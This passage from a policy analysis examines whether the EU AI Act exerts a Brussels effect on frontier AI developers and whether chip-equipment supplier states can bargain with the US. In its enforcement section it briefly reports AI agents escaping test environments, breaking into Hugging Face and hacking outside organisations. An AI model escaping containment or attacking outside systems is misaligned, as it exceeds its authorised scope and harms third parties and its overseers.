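The EU clearly meets the condition on size. Centre for European Reform's *If the "Brussels effect" fades in tech markets* (2025) puts the EU's share of the world's services imports at about 30%, the largest of any economy, and notes that Meta earned 22% of its revenue in Europe and Apple 24%. Zach Meyers argues in the paper that online services are even more exposed to EU rules than goods are. A manufacturer that finds Europe too demanding can ship its goods elsewhere, but an online service already reaches customers everywhere and can add new ones at almost no cost, so it cannot make up lost European revenue by selling elsewhere.

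Meyers' argument fits frontier AI less well. Every answer from a frontier model uses expensive chips, and an American developer that cannot meet demand at home could serve Americans with the chips it would otherwise use for Europeans. The EU therefore has less leverage when compute is scarce.

Companies have also been more willing to apply European rules worldwide when customers like the result. Apple dropped its own iPhone connector worldwide after the EU required a common charger, and several large technology firms apply at least parts of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, everywhere. But Microsoft sold the version of Windows without its own media player only in Europe, and few people wanted it. Meyers suggests that companies risk their reputation if they give an improvement only to Europeans, but have good reason to confine an annoying change to Europe. Some safety measures annoy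 customers, as Fable 5's extra refusals show, and a developer would rather not impose them on people whose governments haven't asked for them.

### One company's choice, in invented numbers

Suppose a developer would earn a profit of 10 in the EU before compliance costs. Following EU rules there costs 2. Extending the same practices to the rest of the world costs another 1, while maintaining a separate version for Europe costs 3. These numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

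| Choice | If a separate version costs 3 | If a separate version costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow EU rules worldwide | 10 − 2 − 1 = 7 | 10 − 2 − 1 = 7 |
| Sell a separate European version | 10 − 2 − 3 = 5 | 10 − 2 − 0.5 = 7.5 |
| Leave the EU market | 0 | 0 |

When a separate version costs 3, the company does best by following EU rules everywhere. When it costs 0.5, the company follows them only in Europe, so there is no Brussels effect. The European market is worth 10 in both cases. Its size explains why the company complies in Europe, but whether the company also changes its product elsewhere depends on how easily it can make a separate version.

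The company could also stay in Europe and ignore the rules. Complying worldwide costs 3 in total, so ignoring the rules is more profitable unless the expected penalty is more than 3. If there is a one-in-ten chance of a penalty of 20, the expected penalty is 2, and the company earns 8 on average by breaking the law. A rule that nobody expects the regulator to enforce therefore has little effect in Europe and even less abroad.

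Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied Bradford's conditions to the AI Act when it was still a proposal. They expected a separate version to be expensive where a rule forces "early forking", meaning changing something fundamental early in development and then maintaining two lines of technology. They expected a separate version to be cheap where companies already adapt products to each region, as with systems that assess creditworthiness. They predicted a de facto effect for some of the systems the Act calls high-risk, such as medical devices and software for managing workers. The whole high-risk category made up an estimated 5–15% of the EU's AI market.

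Siegmann and Anderljung were more tentative about foundation models, the large models that companies adapt into many products. The Commission's draft contained no specific duties for these models, but the two researchers thought that developers might still build them to suit European rules, and that lawmakers might add duties later.

### What the Act requires of model developers

Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models to the final EU AI Act. The draft had sorted AI systems by intended use, which made little sense for a general-purpose model such as the one behind ChatGPT, released three months after Siegmann and Anderljung's paper. Under the Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, pass information to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used to train it.

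Providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", must also tell the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The risks listed in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The Commission can also designate models trained with less computation.

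These duties are broad, and a Code of Practice spells out how to meet them. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including developers. It appeared on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline and three weeks before the duties took effect. Its transparency and copyright chapters concern all providers, while its safety and security chapter concerns only models with systemic risk.

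Signing the Code is voluntary, and companies have the same legal duties under the Act whether or not they sign. Signatories can prove that they comply by following the Code, while other companies must prove it some other way. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

Most leading American developers signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists 21 companies that accepted the whole Code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes xAI's complaint that other requirements are "profoundly detrimental to innovation",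 and reports that Google had reservations too. Meta refused to sign, and the list includes none of the best-known Chinese developers.

### Does the model change, or only the paperwork?

Schwab and colleagues summarise two opposing arguments about whether these duties will affect models outside Europe. Christoph (2026) argues that AI compliance is easier to divide by market than data protection was. The GDPR made companies rebuild the systems in which they stored and processed personal data, and afterwards they had no economic reason to keep a weaker system running elsewhere. But a company can comply with much of the AI Act by writing documents, so it can sell the same model everywhere and, at little extra cost, give European customers the full set of documents and everyone else the minimum.

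Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because a duty to reduce risk might eventually require changes to the model itself, if the EU specifies that duty early enough. Iradukunda (2025) thinks the Code already does this. Its safety measures apply to the model, not to the products that companies build with it, and customising a model for each market is expensive, so Iradukunda expects signatories to follow the Code worldwide.

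Each argument seems right about some of the duties. A developer can hardly limit security to Europe, because a thief who copies the parameters from a data centre in Virginia gets the same model that Europeans use. Similarly, if an evaluation for the European market shows that a model can help someone make a pathogen, the developer has also learned this about the model it sells in Ohio. But a developer can provide customer documentation and reports to regulators only in Europe.

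Safeguards are harder to classify. If a developer trains a model to refuse certain requests, the refusals go wherever the parameters go. Classifiers run alongside the model, and the developer can set them differently for different customers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Restrictions can also vary by country. In January 2026, after users had made the chatbot Grok produce sexualised images of real people, Musk's social network X announced that it would stop Grok from editing photographs in this way for everybody, but would block the generation of such images only where they are illegal. A European version of a frontier model can therefore be cheap to make if only its filters differ, so Iradukunda's argument is much stronger for security and testing than for safeguards.

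Even a change that a developer makes worldwide may have little to do with EU rules. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before the Code existed, and SB 53 now requires large developers to publish one. The Code can have a Brussels effect only where its commitments go beyond what these companies already did or had to do for California. The clearest proof would be a test or safeguard that a developer introduced because of the Code and then kept for customers outside the EU. Such evidence is hard to find, partly because developers seldom explain why they added a test.

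### Companies that cite the Act

The most widely quoted evidence concerns what companies write about the Act. In *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, Hajdari describes a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of more than 100,000 data points on 2,973 companies worldwide. Of the companies that cite the Act in their governance disclosures, 47% have their headquarters outside the EU. American companies make up 35% of this non-EU group, the largest share of any country. The foundation says the Brussels effect "is not yet broad-based, but it is visible".

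Non-EU companies that cite the Act make up only about 3% of the sample. Of all the companies in the sample, 13% (about 386) had a formal AI governance framework. Of those, 53% (about 205) cited the Act, and 47% of the companies citing it (about 96) were non-EU, including roughly 34 American companies.

Citing a law is also weak evidence that anyone has changed a model. The sample covers all sectors, including banks and healthcare firms, so we can learn little from it about the few companies that train frontier models. Many of the foreign companies may also have to comply, since the Act applies to them if they sell AI systems in the EU or if people there use the output. A Chicago company that cites the Act may be describing its legal duties in Europe, which would be ordinary compliance, not spillover.

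The companies that cite the Act tend to have better board oversight and clearer AI strategies, but this may be because large, well-run companies are more likely to have these and also to mention European law. Practice also lags behind policy, with only 12.4% of all the companies requiring a person to review individual AI decisions. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, treats the data as a sign of revival but warns that "influence is not the same as impact". A more convincing study would compare a developer's tests and safeguards before and after August 2025, and for customers inside and outside Europe.

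### What Brussels has done with its powers

The model duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for a year. During that time its AI Office, which has sole authority over the model rules, held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. The Commission has had the powers described earlier since August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the maximum fine is 3% of a company's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

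The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model once the public is using it. The Commission left out some developers because it was already talking to them closely. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and then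 a fine.

By then the Commission also faced security incidents, which were more urgent than missing copyright forms. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic and Google reported similar incidents with their own models. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. The Commission also acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a report required by the Act about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

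In October, the Euronews article *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. By early December, the Commission had apparently not fined any developer or restricted any model under its new powers.

These cases exposed a weakness in the law, because the incidents happened during testing and some of the models were not yet on sale, so they could not be withdrawn from the market. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, asked the Commission and several experts whether the Act applies. The Commission answered that a developer's duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, was less sure, because the Act is product legislation built around the moment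 a company places something on the market.

Harshvardhan Pandit, of Trinity College Dublin, pointed out that a developer can also reply that it has shut down the offending model and now uses a different one. Pandit suggested that regulators look to the Code, whose signatories must reassess risks after a serious incident and add safeguards if the risks are no longer acceptable. Regulators could spell out what this requires, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer fixes the problem. If courts accepted the Commission's reading of the Act, such a demand would give the EU a say in how an American company runs tests in America. The company would have a reason to comply because it sells other models in Europe.

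The AI Office may also be too small for this work. Its unit that evaluates models has 36 people, about a third of the number of technical staff at Britain's AI Security Institute (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office, and the office has opened confidential channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models. These should help it learn of violations, but only its own evaluators can check developers' claims about their models.

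### What the EU has postponed

The rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, called the AI Omnibus, to postpone them. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Siegmann and Anderljung's main predictions about a de facto effect remain untested because the rules they wrote about don't yet apply.

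The Omnibus left model developers' duties in place, and the Commission's powers over them began on the planned date. The original Act had already given developers until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The Omnibus also added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

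### Has American pressure stopped enforcement?

Anton Leicht regards enforcement against frontier developers as politically fragile. According to Schwab and colleagues, he argues that European technology rules could spread in the past partly because few people outside the industry paid attention to them. More people do now, and the US administration criticised even the voluntary Code, accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

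The Commission has nevertheless continued to act against large American companies under other laws. In September 2025 it fined Google €2.95 billion for abusing its position in advertising technology, and President Trump threatened a trade investigation in response. In December it fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. The US trade representative then named European companies, including Mistral, that might face retaliation, and the State Department imposed a visa ban on Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law. In January 2026 the Commission opened another investigation into X, over images made with Grok (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

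The content of the Omnibus also makes it hard to explain as a concession to Washington. It postponed the rules on high-risk systems, which affect many European companies too. A Commission that wanted to appease the US government would have started with the duties of frontier developers, since nearly all that sell in Europe are American. The technical standards for the high-risk rules weren't ready, and European politicians had become worried about the continent's competitiveness.

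None of this shows that the Commission will fine a frontier developer under the AI Act. X's fine was small for a company of its size, and four months of letters and dialogues could reflect either a regulator's care or its fear of retaliation. A fine may have become politically easier since September, when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all supported slowing AI development. Washington would find it harder to describe a fine for a dangerous test as an attack on American innovation when the American companies say they are worried themselves.

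A government could retaliate by deliberately cutting off access to frontier models, as well as by imposing tariffs. ENISA lost its offer of access to Mythos because of the June directive, even though Washington wasn't trying to punish Europe. The EU is therefore in a worse position with frontier AI than with online advertising on the last of the four questions about leverage, whether a jurisdiction can bear the retaliation.

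### Products that Europeans got late or not at all

Developers can respond to European rules by withholding products. Meyers mentions that Apple decided in 2024 not to offer its new AI features in the EU, and that ChatGPT was suspended in Italy after the data protection authority there ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. Meta went further with the Llama models that handle images as well as text. Their licence excluded people and companies based in the EU, although anyone else could download them.

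These cases are weaker evidence about the AI Act than they seem, because Italy's order rested on data protection law and Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. Most of the absences were also short. ChatGPT returned to Italy after about a month, with an age check for Italians and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. Apple's features reached European iPhones in the spring of 2025. Both companies evidently wanted the market more than they disliked the rules, which is consistent with the invented numbers.

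Meta's decision fits the same reasoning. It earned little directly from Europeans who downloaded Llama because it gave the model away. The profit it would lose by staying out was far below 10, so even a modest compliance cost could exceed it. This may also help explain why Meta refused the Code. Market access gives the EU much less leverage over developers of free open-weight models than over companies that sell subscriptions, and Europeans can often get a free model from somewhere else anyway.

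A company can put pressure on European governments by delaying a product, even if it never intends to leave the market. A few months without a popular product cost the company a fraction of a year's profit, while European customers complain to their own governments. The risk for Europe grows as the products become more useful. Meyers wrote in January 2025 that the missing AI services might be curiosities or might greatly raise productivity. Agents now do work that would take a skilled person days, so a long delay would cost European firms much more than it did then.

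### When other legislatures copy the Act

Siegmann and Anderljung also predicted that other countries would adopt laws similar to parts of the Act (a de jure effect), especially countries that trade heavily with the EU. They thought China was more likely than the United States to borrow from it. They considered a "Washington effect" unlikely because the US would probably not pass a stricter law. Congress has not passed one, but in June the US government sent a letter that took two models off the market worldwide, which no European rule has done.

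The best test of copying so far is a study by Schwab and colleagues, carried out through Arcadia Impact, a British organisation. They read laws, official guidance, strategies and draft bills in twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU. They recorded each provision on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions or incident reporting, and noted where they found none. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of these areas, so governments broadly agree about what deserves attention. But only 22% of the provisions are binding, and three-quarters of the binding instruments don't define general-purpose AI.

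The study measures what legal texts contain, so it cannot show whether a government copied Brussels or arrived at a similar idea by itself. It also cannot show whether anyone enforces the rules. Its findings could change if drafts become law. Kenya and Nigeria are preparing some of the most demanding duties in the sample, and Brazil and Chile are also legislating. Still, two years after the Act entered into force, none of the other nineteen jurisdictions had a binding equivalent of its requirement to evaluate models. Mok suggests in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* one reason the effect is weaker than it was for e-commerce and social media. Many governments now want national models trained on their own languages and cultures, and worry that strict rules would hold back their own companies.

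Wider copying of the Act would not necessarily benefit the EU. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, argue that countries which adopt the Act's text will also adopt its weaknesses. The Act borrows its method from product safety law, which measures a risk by multiplying the likelihood of an event by its severity. This works for a faulty appliance, but it works badly for violations of fundamental rights that nobody can quantify, or for small harms that become serious only when they accumulate. The Act's abstract requirements also leave providers and private standards bodies to decide much of what the law means in practice.

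Almada and Radu add that the EU was pushing the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with 46 members, to model its AI treaty on the Act. A treaty based more directly on human rights could have filled some of the gaps, but one that followed the Act would repeat them and make them harder to correct.

Their criticism concerns fundamental rights and applies less to duties to prevent cyberattacks or pandemics, which are closer to the physical dangers that product safety law was designed for. But the incidents of 2026 revealed a related weakness in that area. A law built around placing products on the market doesn't clearly cover a model that does damage before anyone sells it, and a legislature that copied the Act's model rules word for word would create the same uncertainty. California's SB 53 is a better template on this point because it explicitly covers models that a developer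 uses only internally.

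## Can countries that supply chip-making equipment and chips bargain with them?

The EU can pressure developers because they want to sell in Europe. Countries that supply chips and chip-making machines matter at an earlier stage, because a developer cannot build a model without chips. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Germany all have firms that American developers depend on and could not replace for years. So far these countries have bargained mostly over tariffs, export licences and access to chips, and the US government has made the most use of their chokepoints.

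### How a trade network becomes a weapon

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why a few states can coerce others through networks that private companies built for profit. Flows of money, data and goods tend to concentrate in a few hubs. Newcomers join the hub with the most connections because it is cheaper and the other users are already there. The firms at the centre also learn more than their rivals and pull further ahead. A single user then gains little by leaving the network unless many others leave too.

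A state with authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also cut others off from the hub or penalise them for using it, which they call the chokepoint effect. Unlike the Brussels effect, which depends on a large market, these powers are available to a small country if it holds a hub.

The state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, plus laws and agencies that can compel the company running it. In 2019 Farrell and Newman judged that the United States could make American internet companies hand over information but lacked the domestic institutions to order them to cut off other countries. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic looks like an improvised version of the power to order such cutoffs, applied to AI models.

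Hosting a company that other countries depend on does not guarantee control over it. SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments, is based in Belgium. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU objected and passed a law forbidding European companies to comply. SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks anyway, because it feared American penalties more than European ones. The Dutch government now faces a similar problem with ASML, which makes chip-making equipment.

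### Who holds each step

The same few companies help make almost every leading AI chip. ASML's most advanced machines print chip patterns using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. A laser produces the light by hitting droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, and mirrors direct it onto a silicon wafer coated with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. Two German firms, Trumpf and Zeiss, supply the laser and the mirrors respectively. TSMC or another manufacturer prints many layers, etching and cleaning the wafer between them, and then joins the finished processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory.

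| Step | Main suppliers | Share of the market |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
| Mirrors for EUV machines | Zeiss (Germany) | 100% |
| Photoresist | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm (Japan) | About 90% for Japanese firms together |
| Contract chip manufacturing | TSMC (Taiwan) | 71% in late 2025; about 90% for the most advanced chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | 57%, 22% and 21% in late 2025 |
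| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90% |

The squares of the memory shares add up to the concentration score given earlier (57² + 22² + 21² = 4,174). The 90% packaging share is an inference from that step's score of 8,100, which is 90².

The table leaves out several steps that American firms dominate. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the world's AI chips. Synopsys and Cadence make much of the software that chip designers use. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA make machines for depositing, etching and inspecting the layers of a chip. Without them, a factory could not produce anything useful, even if it had ASML's machines. The light source in ASML's EUV machines comes from its developer, Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013.

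### How American law reaches foreign factories

The foreign direct product rule gives the US government legal authority based on these American contributions. A product made abroad can need an American export licence if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is itself such a product. The rule applies only to the products, destinations and customers that the Commerce Department specifies. A separate rule covers foreign goods that contain more than a set proportion of controlled American parts.

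In May 2020, the department extended the rule to chips made for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company that was then TSMC's second-largest customer. TSMC could not run its factories without American tools, so it stopped taking Huawei's orders and ended shipments that September. The government of Taiwan, where TSMC is based, did not have to pass a law or agree to anything.

In December 2024 the department extended the rule to a wide range of chip-making equipment bound for China, but exempted machines exported from the Netherlands and Japan, which had adopted similar controls. South Korea got no exemption, and the same package restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, most of which came from Korean firms. The Netherlands and Japan kept formal authority over their own exporters by adopting much of what the United States wanted.

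### ASML and the Netherlands

ASML does better than any other company in the supply chain on the first two of the four questions about leverage, which are whether the other side needs its product and whether it can find a substitute. TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Intel and Micron all use its EUV machines. Manufacturers can partly make up for not having EUV by using older machines to print each layer in several passes, as China's SMIC has done, but this costs more and spoils more chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

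The Netherlands also has the domestic powers that Farrell and Newman's theory requires. It has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019. According to the Centre for European Reform's *US-China tech rivalry*, the Biden administration pressed the Netherlands and Japan in 2023 to restrict more equipment, and Dutch controls then also covered ASML's best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation before EUV. The Dutch state can evidently stop a delivery, but in both cases it did so at America's urging.

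The Netherlands could hardly withstand the retaliation if it blocked ASML's exports to the United States. Washington could withhold parts of the light source, which ASML cannot quickly build elsewhere. ASML also has some influence over the Dutch government. In 2024, after the company hinted that it might expand abroad, the government promised €2.5 billion for housing, transport and training around ASML's base near Eindhoven.

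A single EU position would make these threats easier to withstand. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe's lack of a cohesive semiconductor policy weakens its bargaining power, and that the United States treats a fragmented Europe as easier to manage. EU member states still largely control their own export licensing, and ASML's machines depend on German suppliers. The Netherlands would therefore need at least Germany's cooperation in any long dispute.

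### TSMC and Taiwan

Losing TSMC's supply would hurt American developers sooner than losing ASML's, because TSMC makes chips that go straight into data centres. Samsung and Intel can make advanced chips, but not in the volume or at the quality that Nvidia needs. TSMC's own factories in Arizona are the most likely substitute. In October 2025, Nvidia presented the first wafer of its Blackwell AI chips made there, though the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Each new plant in Arizona slightly reduces American dependence on Taiwan, and the United States has demanded more of them.

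Taiwan has tried using chip exports as a threat against a much weaker country. In September 2025, after South Africa downgraded Taiwan's representative office, Taiwan announced that it would require approval for exports of many chips to South Africa. It suspended the measure two days later, when South Africa asked for talks. South Africa buys few chips and could do little to harm Taiwan in return.

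The United States is Taiwan's main arms supplier and the only country likely to help defend it against China, so the fourth question, about retaliation, is decisive. A Taiwanese government that stopped shipments to American customers to influence AI development would risk Taiwan's survival. It can instead make Taiwan worth protecting and ask for better terms of trade. In January 2026 the United States agreed to cut its tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%, while Taiwanese companies promised $250 billion of investment. A month later the Supreme Court ruled against emergency tariffs, which meant that the tariff Taiwan had negotiated to reduce was unlawful.

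### South Korea's memory makers

High-bandwidth memory sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. Without this memory, an AI chip would be idle most of the time. SK Hynix and Samsung supply almost four-fifths of it. Woodward and Rogoyski list memory among the parts for which AI demand has created material shortages, and a shortage increases suppliers' leverage because buyers have no alternative source.

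Micron, an American memory maker, limits South Korea's leverage because it already makes about a fifth of the world's supply. It could not replace the Korean makers within a year or two, but the US government could steer its output to American developers while it expanded. South Korea also relies on American troops, and its two memory makers need American permission to run their factories in China. In 2025 Washington cancelled their open-ended authorisation to bring American equipment into those plants and replaced it with approvals they must renew every year.

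South Korea has also faced a supplier's threat, and its experience suggests how such threats can fail. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened its licensing of photoresist and two other materials that Korean chip and display makers bought mostly from Japanese firms. Korean companies drew on their stocks, bought through other countries and helped domestic producers expand, and their factories kept running. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023, after a new Korean president had sought a settlement, but by then its best customers had spent almost four years developing other sources.

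### Hours against years

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the evening the American order arrived. It could do so that quickly because the owner of a model offered over the internet has to serve every request. No supplier of chip-making machines can hurt a developer as fast, because a lithography machine already in a customer's factory keeps working for years.

Suppose a chip manufacturer has 20 EUV machines and expects 5 more each year (these numbers are invented), and ASML stops delivering. The manufacturer's capacity is unaffected at first. After a year it has 20 machines instead of 25, so its capacity is 20% below plan. After two years it has 20 instead of 30, and the gap is 33%. The effect on finished chips comes later, because installing a machine takes months and an advanced wafer then spends three months or more in the factory. An AI developer would notice only when its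 next data centre filled up more slowly than planned, and it could keep training and running models on the chips it already owned.

Suppliers have faster options. EUV machines need constant maintenance by ASML's engineers, so withdrawing service and spare parts could reduce output within weeks or months. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML had told officials it could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan if China invaded. TSMC could hold back finished chips and disrupt deliveries almost at once. But a supplier that used any of these methods against an ally would damage its own business for decades, because customers would start looking for alternatives that a foreign supplier couldn't disable or withhold.

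A threat that takes effect slowly may still have some value. Developers and their investors commit money years ahead on the assumption that chips will arrive, so announcing an embargo could lower share prices and make borrowing harder long before it reduced output. The threat could also help in negotiating long-term arrangements, such as a standing guarantee of access to models. But it cannot quickly restore access for an agency that has just lost a model, because the agency needs the model immediately and the host state can wait.

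### The autumn dispute over ASML's sales to China

The Dutch are worried about the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, an American bill that would make foreign manufacturers follow American restrictions on chip-making equipment for China, whether or not their governments agreed. According to the Centre for European Reform, firms that did not comply would lose access to American components and intellectual property. The bill is thus a broader version of the foreign direct product rule, without the deference to allies that the Dutch had earned by passing their own controls.

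Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, expects that the Act would effectively ban ASML from selling new machines to China, which provides about a fifth of its revenue, and from servicing the machines already there. Dutch diplomats and the royal family had lobbied against it. The Act looked unlikely to pass until reports of illegal sales of Nvidia chips to China revived support for tougher controls. By mid-November, supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill, a common route for measures that might fail on their own.

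The Dutch government called the reach of the US chip export control bill unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 18 November 2026). EU trade ministers discussed it on 30 November, with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, joining by video. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch. The trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said afterwards, "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed" (Xinhua, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*, 2026). He offered closer coordination "through dialogue and on an equal footing".

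Šefčovič also insisted that European controls were effective and that there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU tells Washington not to impose its China chip restrictions on Europe* (2026). This doesn't quite answer the American complaint, because the bill mainly targets sales and repairs that Dutch law allows. Its supporters can accept that nothing leaks and still want the law to be stricter. The two sides disagree over how far to hold China back. Reiners points out that European governments don't share Washington's interest in undermining Chinese AI, since Chinese models give European customers an alternative to American ones.

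Congress was still considering the bill on 4 December, according to The Munich Eye's *EU concerned over US legislation impacting chip industry*. The Centre for European Reform thinks its backers might not find enough votes, or President Trump might veto the legislation that contains it, but expects similar attempts if it fails. Reiners adds that the White House would have discretion over enforcement. ASML would then depend on how each administration chose to enforce the law, even though it holds the strongest chokepoint in the industry.

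### Could Europe trade machines for models?

The EU could use US dependence on ASML's chip-making machines to offset its own dependence on US models, by making deliveries conditional on model access. If Washington withheld the best models from European agencies, the EU would stop the deliveries. The idea is understandably attractive after ENISA's experience in June.

The first difficulty is that ASML does not sell to Anthropic or OpenAI. Its largest EUV customers are Taiwanese and Korean, so an embargo aimed at American developers would first harm TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung, whose governments had done nothing to Europe. Europe could instead withhold machines only from factories in the United States, such as Intel's, but American developers would still have most of their supply, because TSMC makes most of the chips that train their models.

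European law is a problem too. Governments license chip-making machines on security grounds, so a refusal meant to extract a commercial concession would risk a challenge from ASML. A better legal basis might be the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, which allows export restrictions when a foreign government uses trade or investment measures to force a change in European policy. The June directive probably would not qualify, because it was not meant to change European policy. The MATCH Act is more plausibly coercion, since it would override Dutch decisions about Dutch exports. A qualified majority of member states would have to agree, and the procedure allows for months of investigation and talks.

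A voluntary exchange seems more realistic. Europe could tighten its export controls on China in ways it can accept, and ask for guaranteed access to models in return. The Centre for European Reform and Reiners both favour an agreement on China over American compulsion. Washington wants tighter controls now, so it would matter less that withholding machines takes effect slowly. The offer would lose value if Congress passed a law that forced Europe to make the same concession without getting anything in return.

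### Pressure from China

China has found a weak point in ASML's supply chain. In July 2026 it restricted exports to 14 European companies, apparently to retaliate for European measures. One was Sindlhauser Materials, a German maker of precision parts and coatings. Sindlhauser supplies ASML and needs Chinese rare earths, metals used in electronics and optics. By October the company risked going out of business within months, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Tom's Hardware's *EU negotiates sanction swap with China to rescue critical ASML supplier*.

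Under the proposed remedy, China would lift its restrictions on Sindlhauser in exchange for the EU removing one Chinese firm from its list of companies penalised for allegedly helping Russia's war in Ukraine. The EU was expected to move first, with the consent of every member state. China therefore came close to winning a concession on the EU's war-related penalties by denying material to one little-known company, without confronting ASML itself. Small suppliers have less money and smaller stocks than large ones, so restrictions hurt them sooner.

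China has already retaliated against the Netherlands over chips. In September 2025, Dutch ministers issued an order taking control of decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips based in Nijmegen. Within days, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese packaging plant. Carmakers warned of stoppages, and the Netherlands suspended its order in November. Reiners expects that China would also make an example of the Netherlands if ASML gave in to American pressure and stopped servicing machines in China.

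### Pax Silica

The United States also offers its suppliers a partnership through Pax Silica, an initiative it leads to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) lists seven signatories at its launch in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Elcano also counts the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates as founders, and lists Taiwan as a guest. By August 2026, the initiative had 25 signatories.

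In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the signatories promise to cooperate on investment security, reduce excessive dependencies and protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". For a supplier state that wants to trade chips for models, the most valuable promise is that the partners "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, which the text elsewhere says includes frontier foundation models. However, the word "endeavor" means the partners are committed only to trying to provide this access.

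The promise was tested within six months, when the order of 12 June cut off users in Britain, Japan and South Korea, all founding members, as completely as users in Russia. The Commission signed for the EU less than two weeks later (European Commission, 2026, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*), while Fable 5 was still off the market. It confirmed that the declaration was a political statement with no legal force. French critics nevertheless called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report relayed by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Tao, 2026, *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*).

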